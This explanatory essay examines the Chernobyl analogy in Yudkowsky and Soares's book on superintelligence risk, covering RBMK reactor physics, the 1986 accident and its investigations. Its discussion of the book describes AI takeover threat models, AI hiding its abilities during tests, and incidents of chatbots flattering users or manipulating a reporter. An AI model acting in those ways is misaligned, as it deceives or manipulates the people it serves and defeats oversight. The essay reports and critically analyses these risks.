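# Chernobyl and AI Development in Yudkowsky and Soares's "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

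## The Chernobyl reactor and the night of the accident

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Chernobyl appears in the tenth chapter, *A Cursed Problem*, which is about the difficulty of alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Yudkowsky and Soares draw lessons from reactor physics there for five pages, according to *Book Review* in Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

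Most of the physics needed for the comparison concerns how fast a chain reaction can grow and how fast people and machinery can respond.

### Chain reactions and delayed neutrons

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. A neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits, and two or three new neutrons fly out. Some of them split other nuclei, while the rest leak out of the core or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy training text, gives the minimum condition for a self-sustaining reaction as each nucleus that splits producing, on average, at least one neutron that splits another.

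A reactor's power holds steady when the multiplication factor is exactly 1, rises when it is above 1, and falls when it is below 1. Engineers call a reactor with a factor of exactly 1 "critical", which is the normal state of a reactor running at steady power. Operators adjust the factor with control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons. Anything that raises the factor adds "reactivity", and anything that lowers it removes reactivity.

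Nearly all the neutrons from a fission emerge at once and are called prompt neutrons. In a typical core, each lasts about a thousandth of a second before it escapes or an atom absorbs it, so there can be about a thousand generations in a second. If all neutrons were prompt, even a tiny surplus in each generation would compound faster than anyone could move a control rod.

Delayed neutrons make reactors practical. They are about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235, and they come from the radioactive decay of the fission fragments, seconds or even minutes after the fission. Designers arrange the core so that the prompt neutrons alone fall slightly short of sustaining the reaction and the delayed ones make up the difference. Each generation of the reaction then depends on delayed neutrons, which slows its growth.

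A reactor becomes prompt critical when prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction, without the delayed ones. This happens once the multiplication factor exceeds 1 by roughly the fraction of neutrons that are delayed (about 1.0065 for uranium-235). The margin is narrower in fuel that has spent a long time in a reactor, because some of its uranium has turned into plutonium-239, which yields only about a third as many delayed neutrons as uranium-235.

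A worked example gives a sense of the difference. Take a neutron lifetime ℓ of one millisecond, as a round figure, and let k be the multiplication factor for prompt neutrons alone. Starting from N₀ neutrons, the number after a time t is approximately

N(t) = N₀ · e^((k − 1)t/ℓ)

For a reactor 0.1 percent past prompt criticality, k is 1.001. Dividing the excess of 0.001 by 0.001 seconds gives a growth rate of 1 per second, so the power rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, every second. For a reactor 1 percent past prompt criticality, the rate is 10 per second, so the power rises by a factor of e every tenth of a second and by a factor of about 22,000 every second.

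If the same 0.1 percent is measured from ordinary criticality, where delayed neutrons still control the rate of growth, the power makes a small initial jump and then takes about 57 seconds to grow by a factor of e. Engineers call this time the reactor period, as defined in DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993). A period of a minute gives an operator time to read a dial, think and move a rod. A tenth of a second is too short for an operator to react, and the emergency rods at Chernobyl took 18 seconds to travel all the way into the core.

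### Xenon, steam and graphite

Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor type that used graphite as its moderator and water as its coolant. A moderator slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes the core as a cylinder of graphite blocks 7 metres high and 12 metres across, with almost 1,700 vertical tubes through it for the fuel and control rods. Water flowed up past the fuel and boiled, and the steam drove two turbines.

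Xenon poisoning occurs in all reactors of this general kind. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over some hours into xenon-135, an extremely strong absorber of neutrons. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as the iodine produces it. When operators cut the power, the number of neutrons drops immediately but the existing iodine keeps decaying, so xenon accumulates for several hours before its own decay clears it. Meanwhile it suppresses the reaction, and operators have to withdraw rods to keep the power up. Xenon can't be relied on to hold the power down, because if the power climbs again, the neutrons burn the xenon away and the reactivity returns.

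The positive void coefficient was more specific to the RBMK. "Voids" are steam bubbles in the coolant. Water absorbs some neutrons, and in reactors that also use it as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons, boiling tends to shut the reaction down because the neutrons no longer slow enough. An RBMK uses graphite as its moderator, so when water turned to steam, the core absorbed fewer neutrons but still slowed them. The power could then rise, which made more steam and raised the power again.

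The strength of this feedback depended on the state of the fuel. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, is the official reassessment of the causes by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers. It reports later calculations that gave a negative void coefficient for a core of fresh fuel and a strongly positive one once the fuel had reached its usual mix of new and old. In that second state, losing all the coolant would have added reactivity worth four to five times the delayed neutron fraction. An addition equal to that fraction is enough to take a critical reactor to prompt criticality. In normal operation, other effects outweighed the effect of the steam, so a quick rise in power still tended to correct itself, but on the night of the accident they no longer outweighed it.

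One reason was the position of the control rods. The operating reactivity margin measures how much control-rod absorption is available in the core, expressed as a number of equivalent rods. At a margin of 30, withdrawing every rod would add as much reactivity as 30 standard rods control. The plant's procedures required the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor below a margin of 26 and a shutdown at 15 or less. With few rods in the core, water accounted for a larger share of the remaining absorption, so its boiling raised reactivity more. The rods' design also mattered, because a low margin meant that many of them were at the very top of their travel.

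An RBMK control rod had an absorber at the top and a length of graphite hanging below it on a connecting piece. When the absorber was withdrawn, the graphite, rather than water, took its place in the channel. This made the rod more effective, because inserting it replaced graphite, which absorbs few neutrons, with a strong absorber. But the graphite was shorter than the 7-metre core. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and another 1.25 metres below.

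If someone now orders a scram, the emergency shutdown that inserts all the rods, the absorber replaces water near the top boundary of the core, where there are few neutrons to catch. At the bottom, the graphite pushes out water that was absorbing neutrons, so reactivity there rises. This is called the positive scram effect. The rods moved at no more than 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite needed at least three seconds to clear the water below it. A rod that started partway down would have begun to reduce reactivity much sooner.

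The size of the core made this worse. An RBMK was so large that distant regions could behave almost like separate reactors. Just before the accident, the upper and lower halves were running nearly independently, with a heavy concentration of xenon between them. Inserting the shutdown rods could therefore make the lower half supercritical even as their absorbers entered the upper half.

### 25 and 26 April 1986

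The accident happened during a safety test. If the plant lost its electrical supply, the pumps that pushed water through the core would be without power for about 45 seconds until backup generators took over. Engineers had noticed that a turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops. The test was meant to show how long the rotation would last and how much electricity it would yield, according to a passage from Plokhy's history of the disaster quoted in The Frumious Consortium's blog review, *Chernobyl by Serhii Plokhy* (2023). Earlier attempts at the plant had failed. In 1985 the voltage dropped too fast, so the engineers wanted to try new voltage regulators. They chose the hours before Unit 4 was due to stop for maintenance and planned to run the test at a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts, a little over a fifth of the reactor's full output.

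Operators began lowering the power at 01:06 on 25 April, and by 03:47 the reactor was at 1,600 megawatts, about half power. At 13:05 they disconnected one of the two turbines. At 14:00 they isolated the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan specified. Also at 14:00, the Kiev power grid controller asked them to postpone the test. The reactor stayed at about half power for another nine hours.

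The margin readings from that day appear to reflect xenon building up and then declining. The margin started at 31 equivalent rods, fell to 13.2 by 07:10, and had recovered to 16.8 at 15:20 and 26 at 23:10, when the operators resumed the power reduction.

At 00:05 the power was 720 megawatts, close to the planned level. At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 megawatts, the operators transferred it from one automatic control system to another, and the power collapsed to 30 megawatts. Investigators never established why the power collapsed. The chain reaction had almost stopped, and most of the remaining power was heat from radioactive decay.

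Raising the power again was difficult because xenon was building up, the graphite had cooled, and there was less steam in the channels, all of which suppressed the reaction. The operators withdrew more control rods. By 01:03 they had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts, and they went ahead with the test at that power. Earlier, at 00:43, they had blocked the signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically when the second turbine stopped, so that they could repeat the test if the first run failed.

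The test plan also called for running all eight main circulation pumps, four on power from the slowing turbine and four on outside power to keep the core cool afterwards. When the operators switched on the seventh and eighth pumps, at 01:03 and 01:07, the extra flow left even less steam in the core. Reactivity fell again, and the operators had to withdraw more rods. The water entering the core was now very close to boiling, so a slight change in temperature or pressure could turn much of it to steam. Engineers later calculated, from data the plant's computer had stored at 01:22:30, that the margin was down to eight equivalent rods.

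At 01:23:04 the operators closed the steam valves of the remaining turbine to begin the test. As the turbine slowed, its four pumps slowed too, and the flow of water through the core started to drop.

At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, on the foreman's instructions according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the rods began to move down. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that power was rising dangerously fast. It had already passed 530 megawatts. By 01:23:47 pressure was jumping in the drums that separated steam from water, and the flow from the four pumps on outside power had fallen by 40 percent. At 01:23:49 an alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst. In the nine seconds since the button was pressed, the rods could have covered at most about half of the core's height. The chief reactor control engineer's log entry for 01:24 records severe shocks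 and rods that stopped before they reached the bottom.

Nobody measured the reactor's peak power. The historian Adam Higginbotham said in Science Friday's *The Disastrous Days of April 1986* that the final events happened too quickly for the plant's instruments to record. Estimates of the peak range from 140 to 400 times full power.

It is also uncertain what started the surge. As the pumps slowed, boiling may have begun at the bottom of the core and spread up the channels, or the positive scram effect may have started the surge when the rods began to move. The IAEA considers it likely that steam produced as the coolant flow fell added some reactivity, and calls the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". Both mechanisms were present, and either could have destroyed the reactor in its state at the time.

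The fuel broke apart, and its hot fragments turned the surrounding water into steam almost instantly. The space around the core could withstand about two channels bursting at once. Many more burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne plate covering the reactor and tore the remaining channels apart. Witnesses heard two explosions. The second was most probably caused by hydrogen, which forms when steam reacts with the hot zirconium of the fuel tubes. One crew member died at once and another within hours. Twenty-nine more people died soon afterwards, 28 of them from acute radiation poisoning.

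## The authors' argument from Chernobyl

Chernobyl is one of three engineering cases in chapter 10, alongside space probes and computer security. *Resources for Chapter 10*, a page on the book's website, lists the questions Yudkowsky and Soares take up: what makes an engineering problem hard, what people can learn from hard problems they have already faced, and how to act when they learn in advance that a problem is hard. They extend the argument in an online supplement. Yudkowsky published a harsher version of part of the argument in a January 2025 thread, eight months before the book came out.

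At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers can safely test their alignment methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. The methods then have to work on an AI that could.
2. Engineers sometimes get such a thing right on the first attempt, but only when they understand it well enough to predict its behaviour in conditions they have never tested.
3. Gaps in understanding do the most damage in systems that run fast, have narrow margins, amplify themselves and are full of complications. Reactors have these features, and a superintelligence would have them to a greater degree.
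4. Physicists knew how a reactor like Chernobyl's worked, and it still blew up. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goes on inside an AI.

It follows that today's developers should expect to fail, and nobody would survive to learn from the failure.

### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI at the point where a system becomes able to kill everyone, or to resist being aligned. In their account, people survive a failed experiment before that point but not after it. Developers can test the AI that comes before, but they will have to rely on the AI that comes after. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the supplement, calls this gap the fundamental difficulty of the field.

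They illustrate this with a co-worker named Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country and first try him out as mock dictator of your town. He may behave impeccably, but the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so you learn little from the trial about what he would do with a real army and a parliament to intimidate. An AI with no realistic way to take over is in the same position as Bob in the town.

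One way to close the gap might be to trick a weak AI into believing it could seize power, and train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled, and that being told you have a weapon is different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Another idea is to read the AI's internal states and recreate in the laboratory the state it would enter if it had a real opportunity to seize power. They accept that a good enough theory of cognition might allow this, but the theory would be untested in the one case that matters. An AI's mind may also change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and it may build successors whose internals differ from anything the researchers studied.

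A large amount of evidence doesn't necessarily help either. In a thought experiment in the supplement, aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Physicists who had just discovered Newtonian mechanics could cite successful predictions from a thousand fields. Their payload would still miss, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light, and the only warnings would be small anomalies such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of Mercury's orbit, despite all the other evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator could tell that refusing was right.

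Engineers cannot retrieve a space probe to fix a design error, so it has to work once launched. Some probes do, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to robust tools and strong predictive theories. Reactors add another difficulty, because a reactor can fail too quickly for its operators to act, even when they are standing next to it.

### What reactors and superintelligence are said to share

The book draws four warnings from reactors: fast processes, narrow margins, feedback loops and complications.

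Speed matters because it removes the chance to correct a mistake. At Chernobyl, a fuel channel burst about nine seconds after an operator pressed the shutdown button. In a review that describes the book's Chernobyl passage, the blogger cipher puts the timescale of such a runaway reaction at microseconds. That is far too short for Chernobyl, but people can't do much in nine seconds either. With AI, the concern is speed of thought. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to outpace people because AIs think much faster, need no breaks, and can be copied almost instantly, whereas a human adult takes about 20 years to produce. On cipher's reading, the danger is an adversary that could out-think people a thousand times over, possibly before they had realised what they had built.

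The narrow margin in a reactor is the 0.65 percent between ordinary criticality and prompt criticality. A reactor has to reach ordinary criticality to be useful, but it becomes uncontrollable past prompt criticality, so its operators have to work close to the point where they would lose control. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in a similar position, except that the companies don't know where that point is. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they picture the companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

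The margin for error in an AI's goals may also be narrow. In an interview with Jim Rutt, *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, Soares called goodness "a really narrow target" that an AI would not hit by accident. A reader's review on the forum LessWrong, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, lists "fragility" among the alignment problem's cursed properties, meaning that a small misalignment can grow into a catastrophic difference.

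The feedback loop at Chernobyl was between steam and power. The corresponding loop in AI is an AI that does AI research. It helps build a more capable system, which then builds an even more capable one, and so on. People in the field call this an intelligence explosion.

The physics of a chain reaction is simple, but complications from xenon, the design of the control rods and the size of the core made the Chernobyl reactor much harder to predict. According to cipher, the book shows how several unusual conditions combined in a way that the design had not allowed for and nobody would have guessed.

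In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), Soares gave examples of unexpected behaviour in AI. When a version of ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI could not find and remove the cause, so it added an instruction to stop flattering them, which by Soares's account largely failed. When Elon Musk thought his company's chatbot Grok was too "woke", an attempt to retrain it ended with Grok calling itself Hitler. The Grok case is a little like the positive scram effect because the correction itself did the damage, but the people in charge of Grok had time to notice and try again.

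Unlike reactor safety, computer security involves an opponent. Nobody at Chernobyl was looking for the combination of conditions that destroyed the reactor. A hacker does look for such combinations, and with enough time may find the one case in billions that the defenders overlooked. A misaligned superintelligence would look for them too, so the rarity of a dangerous combination would be little reassurance to a developer.

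### What the engineers knew

A physicist can calculate how fast a reactor's power will grow at a given multiplication factor. Nobody can do anything comparable for an AI, and the fourth step of the argument depends on this difference. Chapter 10 contrasts people who worked with a reactor whose physics was known with AI developers who do not understand what they build.

The second half of the contrast depends on how companies make AI models. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. An automated process adjusts them slightly after each piece of training data until the model's outputs become useful. AI Frontiers reports that the book compares this to growing a plant, which anyone can do with water, soil and sunlight without understanding photosynthesis. Biologists would struggle to predict a person's behaviour from a DNA sequence, and AI engineers know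 even less about how a model's weights produce its behaviour. Soares also told Rutt that people wrote and understand the program that adjusts the numbers, but do not understand the resulting model.

Rutt objected that researchers were making progress in interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Soares answered that models were growing faster than anyone's understanding of them. His example was Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter it had fallen in love with him and tried to break up his marriage. Sydney was perhaps a hundred times smaller than the models of late 2025, but Soares had still seen no paper that explained in detail what had been going on inside it.

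The claim about Chernobyl is less straightforward, because it matters who understood the reactor. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that small technical communities recognised the RBMK's instability at low power, while the Soviet authorities withheld this information from the operators. The argument can still hold if it is about what scientists knew rather than what the operators had been taught. Somebody in the Soviet Union knew about the weakness and could have warned the control room, whereas nobody has the equivalent knowledge about AI if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. But the argument is weaker if it depends on the operators having understood their reactor.

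Yudkowsky and Soares also judge developers by how they talk. Later in the book, they discuss proposals such as making AIs "care about truth" or having AI solve the alignment problem. In a line that Transformer quotes, they write that engineers don't sound like this "when they know exactly what they're doing".

In a January 2025 thread, Yudkowsky made a different comparison, about safety rules. He wrote that AI falls below the safety standard "AT CHERNOBYL", and that AI companies have no equivalent of the rule requiring 15 control rods. That rule set the value of a calculated quantity, the operating reactivity margin, at which the crew had to shut the reactor down. It did not prevent the accident, but the plant at least had a defined limit, and Yudkowsky's complaint is that AI companies have none.

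A company could answer the argument in the thread by adopting a limit, but not the one in the book. The 15-rod limit was meaningful because physicists could work out how a reactor behaves with few rods in the core. Without a similar theory of AI, a company would have trouble knowing what to measure or where to set the limit.

### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky and Soares use the first nuclear reactor as an example of a case in which understanding was enough. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another part of the supplement, describes the pile that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built in 1942 under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. It contained 45,000 graphite blocks, weighing 330 tonnes in total, and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium dioxide. High-school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked the blocks. The pile had no containment building, and one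 control rod was a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it. Arthur Compton, the physicist who hosted the project, didn't ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse.

On 2 December 1942, Fermi ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the pile's radioactivity would now climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings increased it about 16,000-fold before Fermi shut the pile down.

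The multiplication factor during the run was about 1.0006, so Fermi had used less than a tenth of the margin between criticality and prompt criticality. He knew about delayed neutrons and why he should go no further. If the pile had been 0.1 percent past prompt criticality, with a neutron lifetime of a millisecond, its power would have doubled every 0.7 seconds and completed the same 14 doublings in under ten seconds.

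Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the team avoided disaster "by understanding, not by safety theater". Inspectors and a thick rulebook would have helped little if nobody had known what was happening inside the pile.

They also imagine Chicago without Fermi, in a dialogue between two characters whose names come from Galileo. Simplicio says that every self-reinforcing process reaches a limit, so it must be safe to add more bricks. Salviati replies that a bullet's speed is limited too, but it will still go through you. When Simplicio points out that scientists can't agree on where the danger begins, Salviati takes their disagreement as a reason to stop adding bricks.

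The story is an imperfect test of understanding against rules, because Fermi's problem was much easier than the one facing the night shift at Chernobyl. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, he ran the pile at very low power and so avoided many of the complications of commercial reactors. They also accept that he could have been wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had thought that one of the two kinds of lithium in it was inert. A similar surprise in 1942 might have left an exclusion zone around Chicago. Yudkowsky and Soares don't condemn Fermi for taking the risk, partly because it was wartime and partly because the experiment could not have wiped out humanity.

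Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly cautious about how far these comparisons go. In the supplement, they answer "Yes" to the question *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* and write that analogies "only apply in narrow ways". They think AI could even be easier than reactor engineering in one respect, because nobody can choose the laws of physics, but people who really understood how to craft an AI could choose a good deal about how it thinks. They don't believe anyone is close to that understanding. The difference they stress most is that after a reactor explodes, people elsewhere can study what happened and do better next time.

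### Chernobyl in chapter 12

Chernobyl comes up again in chapter 12, *I Don't Want to Be Alarmist*, which is partly about why people play down catastrophic risks. The chapter pairs Chernobyl with the *Titanic*. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-education site at the University of Texas, quotes the main claim, that when authority figures insist a disaster cannot happen, people "have difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun".

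Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument to reply to people who expect the world to stop in time once the danger from AI becomes plain. They think it may never become plain enough. Nobody knows when an AI would start to hide its abilities during a test, or when it would be too late to intervene, and the people best placed to notice have a financial and reputational stake in the answer. The book's other example is leaded petrol, which companies kept selling for decades when there were many warning signs but no definitive proof.

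## What the accident investigations and histories show

Yudkowsky and Soares's contrast between Chernobyl and AI depends on somebody having understood the Chernobyl reactor. The physicists and designers knew about its main faults before 1986 but had not worked out what they could do together. The ministries and regulators had been warned but mostly left the reactors as they were. By most accounts, the operators on shift didn't know that the reactor's shutdown button could increase its power.

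The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow supervised the science of the RBMK reactor, and NIKIET designed it. Both institutes worked under the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran the nuclear weapons programme. A separate Ministry of Power operated Chernobyl. According to the IAEA, the body that supervised nuclear safety was a division of Medium Machine Building until 1984, so for most of the RBMK's history the designers and their regulator answered to the same minister.

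### The Soviet account of 1986

A Soviet delegation led by Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute presented the first detailed account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. The delegation blamed "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the plant's staff. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted this explanation in INSAG-1, the report they issued the next month. They also criticised the design and recommended plants that were as far as possible invulnerable to operator error. But they had no evidence for judging whether the plant's rules suited the reactor, and the IAEA later acknowledged that they had not tried to work out other explanations.

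The delegation left out the positive scram effect, the control-rod fault that could make an emergency shutdown raise the power. The Kurchatov Institute already knew about it. On 1 May, five days after the accident, the head of its research group on RBMK safety, V. P. Volkov, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov. Volkov attributed the accident to the design of the core and a poor understanding of its physics, not to the operators' actions. The institute then compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data, and only the one involving the rods' graphite sections fitted. Aleksandrov chaired two meetings in June at which officials nevertheless blamed only the staff.

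Western analysts found the omission themselves when they tried to reproduce the surge from the Soviet data. Boiling alone did not easily supply enough reactivity, so they proposed that the rods had added some. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who later led an official inquiry, told Nuclear Engineering International that he still did not understand why the people who first knew the facts presented the other version. He guessed that the ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

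### The 1992 revision

The Soviet nuclear regulator set up Steinberg's commission in 1990. NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the reactor's recorded data, but the commission found the data among the evidence from the criminal case. The Supreme Court kept that evidence in a separate room because the papers were radioactive. The commission's report, which became an annex to INSAG-7, found that the reactor's design violated nine articles of the Soviet Union's own nuclear safety regulations. The safety report that regulators had approved for Unit 4 listed no violations.

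The IAEA's advisers then went back over the charges against the operators.

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Withdrawn. No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| An operator's error made the power collapse to 30 megawatts | Withdrawn. The cause is unknown |
| The crew switched off the emergency core cooling | Withdrawn. The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
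| The crew blocked the automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines | Withdrawn. Procedures required this at low power |
| The crew disabled protection linked to the steam drums | Mostly withdrawn. They failed to reset one water-level limit, but a second stayed active |
| The crew ran all eight pumps | Partly kept. No rule forbade it, but the flow through some pumps was too high |
| The crew let the reactivity margin fall too low | Kept, but for reasons the advisers had not appreciated in 1986 |

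The advisers still thought the crew's critical actions were "most ill judged", and most strongly criticized the decision to change the test on the spot when the crew couldn't reach the planned power. With almost all the rods fully raised, an emergency shutdown would have been slow to take effect even if the rods had been well designed. The advisers also saw carelessness in running the plant for about 11 hours without its emergency cooling. But they now gave more weight to the design, and called it "reprehensible" that the rod fault had gone uncorrected for so long.

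IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, writes that nobody who understood how to operate a reactor had reviewed the test plan, and quotes Legasov comparing the test to pilots experimenting with their engines in flight. The claim about the review seems too strong, since Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, drew up the plan. Steinberg's commission found nothing wrong with the idea of the test, but objected that its planners did not know how an RBMK would behave under the test conditions and that the regulations did not require them to ask the designers.

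### The warnings before 1986

The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK, released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but members of a commission that the ministry set up the following year understood that the reactor's design was to blame. In the resolution that set up the commission, the Kurchatov Institute asked for an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the effect of steam. The Leningrad crew had also been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. Nobody told the people in charge of the other RBMK plants the real cause, and the IAEA found that Chernobyl's staff did not know it.

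Measurements at Leningrad and Chernobyl had shown how strong the steam effect became in partly used fuel. According to Malko's *The Chernobyl Reactor*, experiments had also pointed to a remedy by the late 1970s, which was to use fuel enriched to 2.4 percent and put about 80 permanent absorbers in the core. The industry made these changes only after the accident. A 1980 study by NIKIET listed several conditions that made the reactor less stable, including higher coolant flow, a lower reactivity margin and more heavily used fuel. It added that power could become very uneven at low levels. All of these were present at Unit 4 on the night of the accident.

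In November and December 1983, physicists discovered the positive scram effect while starting up two new reactors, Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that the effect could appear when a reactor dropped to half power, for example after operators switched off one turbine, because xenon would then reduce the margin. Unit 4 was in roughly that condition on the afternoon before it exploded. The institute added that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations".

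NIKIET told the RBMK plants in February 1984 that it would limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 and require the rest to sit at least half a metre inside the core. The limit was never added to the operating instructions. It might not have helped much, because Steinberg's commission calculated that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, less than the eight at Chernobyl just before the test. A NIKIET document that Malko cites said the effect could occur only when the neutrons were concentrated towards the bottom of the core, but on the night of the accident they were concentrated towards the top.

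The designers also calculated that in a major loss of coolant, reactivity would rise at first and then turn negative, so the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed that reactivity would keep rising. Steinberg's commission found no calculations or measurements of the steam effect below half power. Three-dimensional models good enough for such a large core became available only shortly before the accident.

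### What the operators knew about the reactivity margin

The operators knew the 15-rod shutdown rule but had not learned why the margin mattered in an emergency. The procedures treated the margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core, and left it out of their list of important quantities to control. The section on planned shutdowns did not mention it.

The operators had no dial showing the margin. They could add up the positions of the rods by hand, correcting for an uneven scale, or use a computer about 50 metres from the control desk. The computer took 10 to 15 minutes to gather its readings and calculate the margin, and no alarm sounded when the margin fell too low. On the morning of 25 April, an operator noted in the log that the program was unreliable because it left out 12 rods. The IAEA thinks the operator probably realised that the margin was falling but did not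 know its value.

Later calculations showed that with a margin of about 30 rods, an emergency shutdown reduced reactivity strongly. At 15 rods, it removed less than one delayed neutron fraction in the first six seconds, and at seven, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. After the accident, the authorities raised the shutdown limit from 15 rods to 30.

Operators could even have reached the danger zone without breaking a rule. Steinberg's commission described a case in which the protection system automatically cut a reactor running at full power, with a margin of 26 rods, to between 200 and 300 megawatts. About an hour later, xenon could have reduced the margin to below 15 rods, and the shutdown the rules then required could have caused a similar accident.

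Malko, by contrast, writes that the operators were familiar with the rod fault and called it the "end-rods effect". He gives no source, but NIKIET did write to the plants in 1984, so some of the staff may have heard of the fault. Dyatlov recalled that operators had occasionally seen alarms for rising power just after a shutdown and dismissed them as false. Operators could have seen the effect, or even had a name for it, without realising that it could destroy the reactor.

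The reactor's chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal, seems to have assumed that the operators had better instructions than they did. In a passage reproduced in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov quoted him as saying that special absorbers controlled the steam effect, "as strictly specified in the operating instructions". Dyatlov replied that the core had no such absorbers in 1986 and that there were no such instructions. Legasov also described an industry in which the people who best understood the reactor's weaknesses were furthest from the plants.

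### Dyatlov's objections and the start of the surge

Dyatlov was in the control room during the test and received a severe dose of radiation. He went to prison in December 1986 and was released in 1990 because of his health. In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that INSAG-7 still blamed the staff for an explosion that the reactor's own emergency system had caused. He wrote that the IAEA's advisers had accused people of violating documents that they had never seen.

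Dyatlov's main factual claim was that somebody pressed the shutdown button in calm conditions, only because the work was finished. He also argued that the water began to boil near the top of the core, not at the bottom. The slowing pumps reduced the flow by about 10 percent over 36 seconds, and he thought the automatic controls could easily handle that. He had chosen 700 megawatts for the test because he expected to check some safety valves that needed a lot of steam, and he thought 200 megawatts was enough for the remaining work.

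He accepted some blame for the low margin. He argued that xenon made a fall to 15 rods unavoidable, but that the crew had the other seven "on their conscience". He estimated that those seven rods increased the steam effect by 0.14 percentage points, when it was already 2.5 to 3 percent. His calculation covers only the steam effect, but the low margin also left more rods at the top, where the positive scram effect was strongest.

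Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the reactor, but the records support him on the timing. Steinberg's commission found no increase in power before the operator pressed the button, and nothing that required the operators to intervene. In 1991 the commission could not establish why the operator had pressed it, though Steinberg now gives the same reason as Dyatlov.

Experts still disagree somewhat about whether the rods were enough to cause the accident. NIKIET concluded in 1990 that their effect was too small to destroy the fuel and that something else must have contributed, such as a pump failure. Steinberg's commission replied that nobody had produced evidence for this and that small changes in the starting conditions greatly changed the results. Malko suspects that the operator pressed the button because he saw the power rising quickly, and cites simulations in which only boiling and the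 rods together explain the accident. The IAEA did not take a firm position, and argued that it hardly mattered which fault came first.

### The historians' judgements

Historians have mostly looked for causes beyond the operators' actions. Serhii Plokhy, in *Chernobyl: History of a Tragedy* (2018), traces the accident to flaws in both the Soviet political system and the nuclear industry. Adam Higginbotham's *Midnight in Chernobyl* (2019) describes a secretive bureaucracy that let a dangerous reactor into service and then made scapegoats of its operators. Sonja Schmid is more sympathetic to the planners. In *Producing Power* (2015), a history of the Soviet nuclear industry, she argues that they had understandable reasons for choosing the RBMK reactor and explains how the industry came to rely on skilled operators for safety.

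Steinberg's account of the choice fits hers. Soviet factories could not make enough pressure vessels for the main alternative to the RBMK, but they could easily make the RBMK's parts. Secrecy is the most common theme in later judgements. Lyman (2026), in *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, ranks secrecy above bad design, poor analysis and weak regulation. The Carnegie Endowment holds that the operators' ignorance led them to do exactly the wrong thing.

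### Checking the book's claims

The investigations and histories partly support the claim that people understood the Chernobyl reactor. Physicists understood chain reactions, xenon and delayed neutrons very well, and they had found the reactor's two worst faults by 1983. Volkov could explain the explosion within five days, and the industry announced its main technical fixes within about six weeks. But nobody had properly analysed how the reactor would behave at low power with its rods raised. The accident was partly a failure of understanding, so Yudkowsky and Soares's contrast between a known reactor and an unknown AI is less sharp than it first appears.

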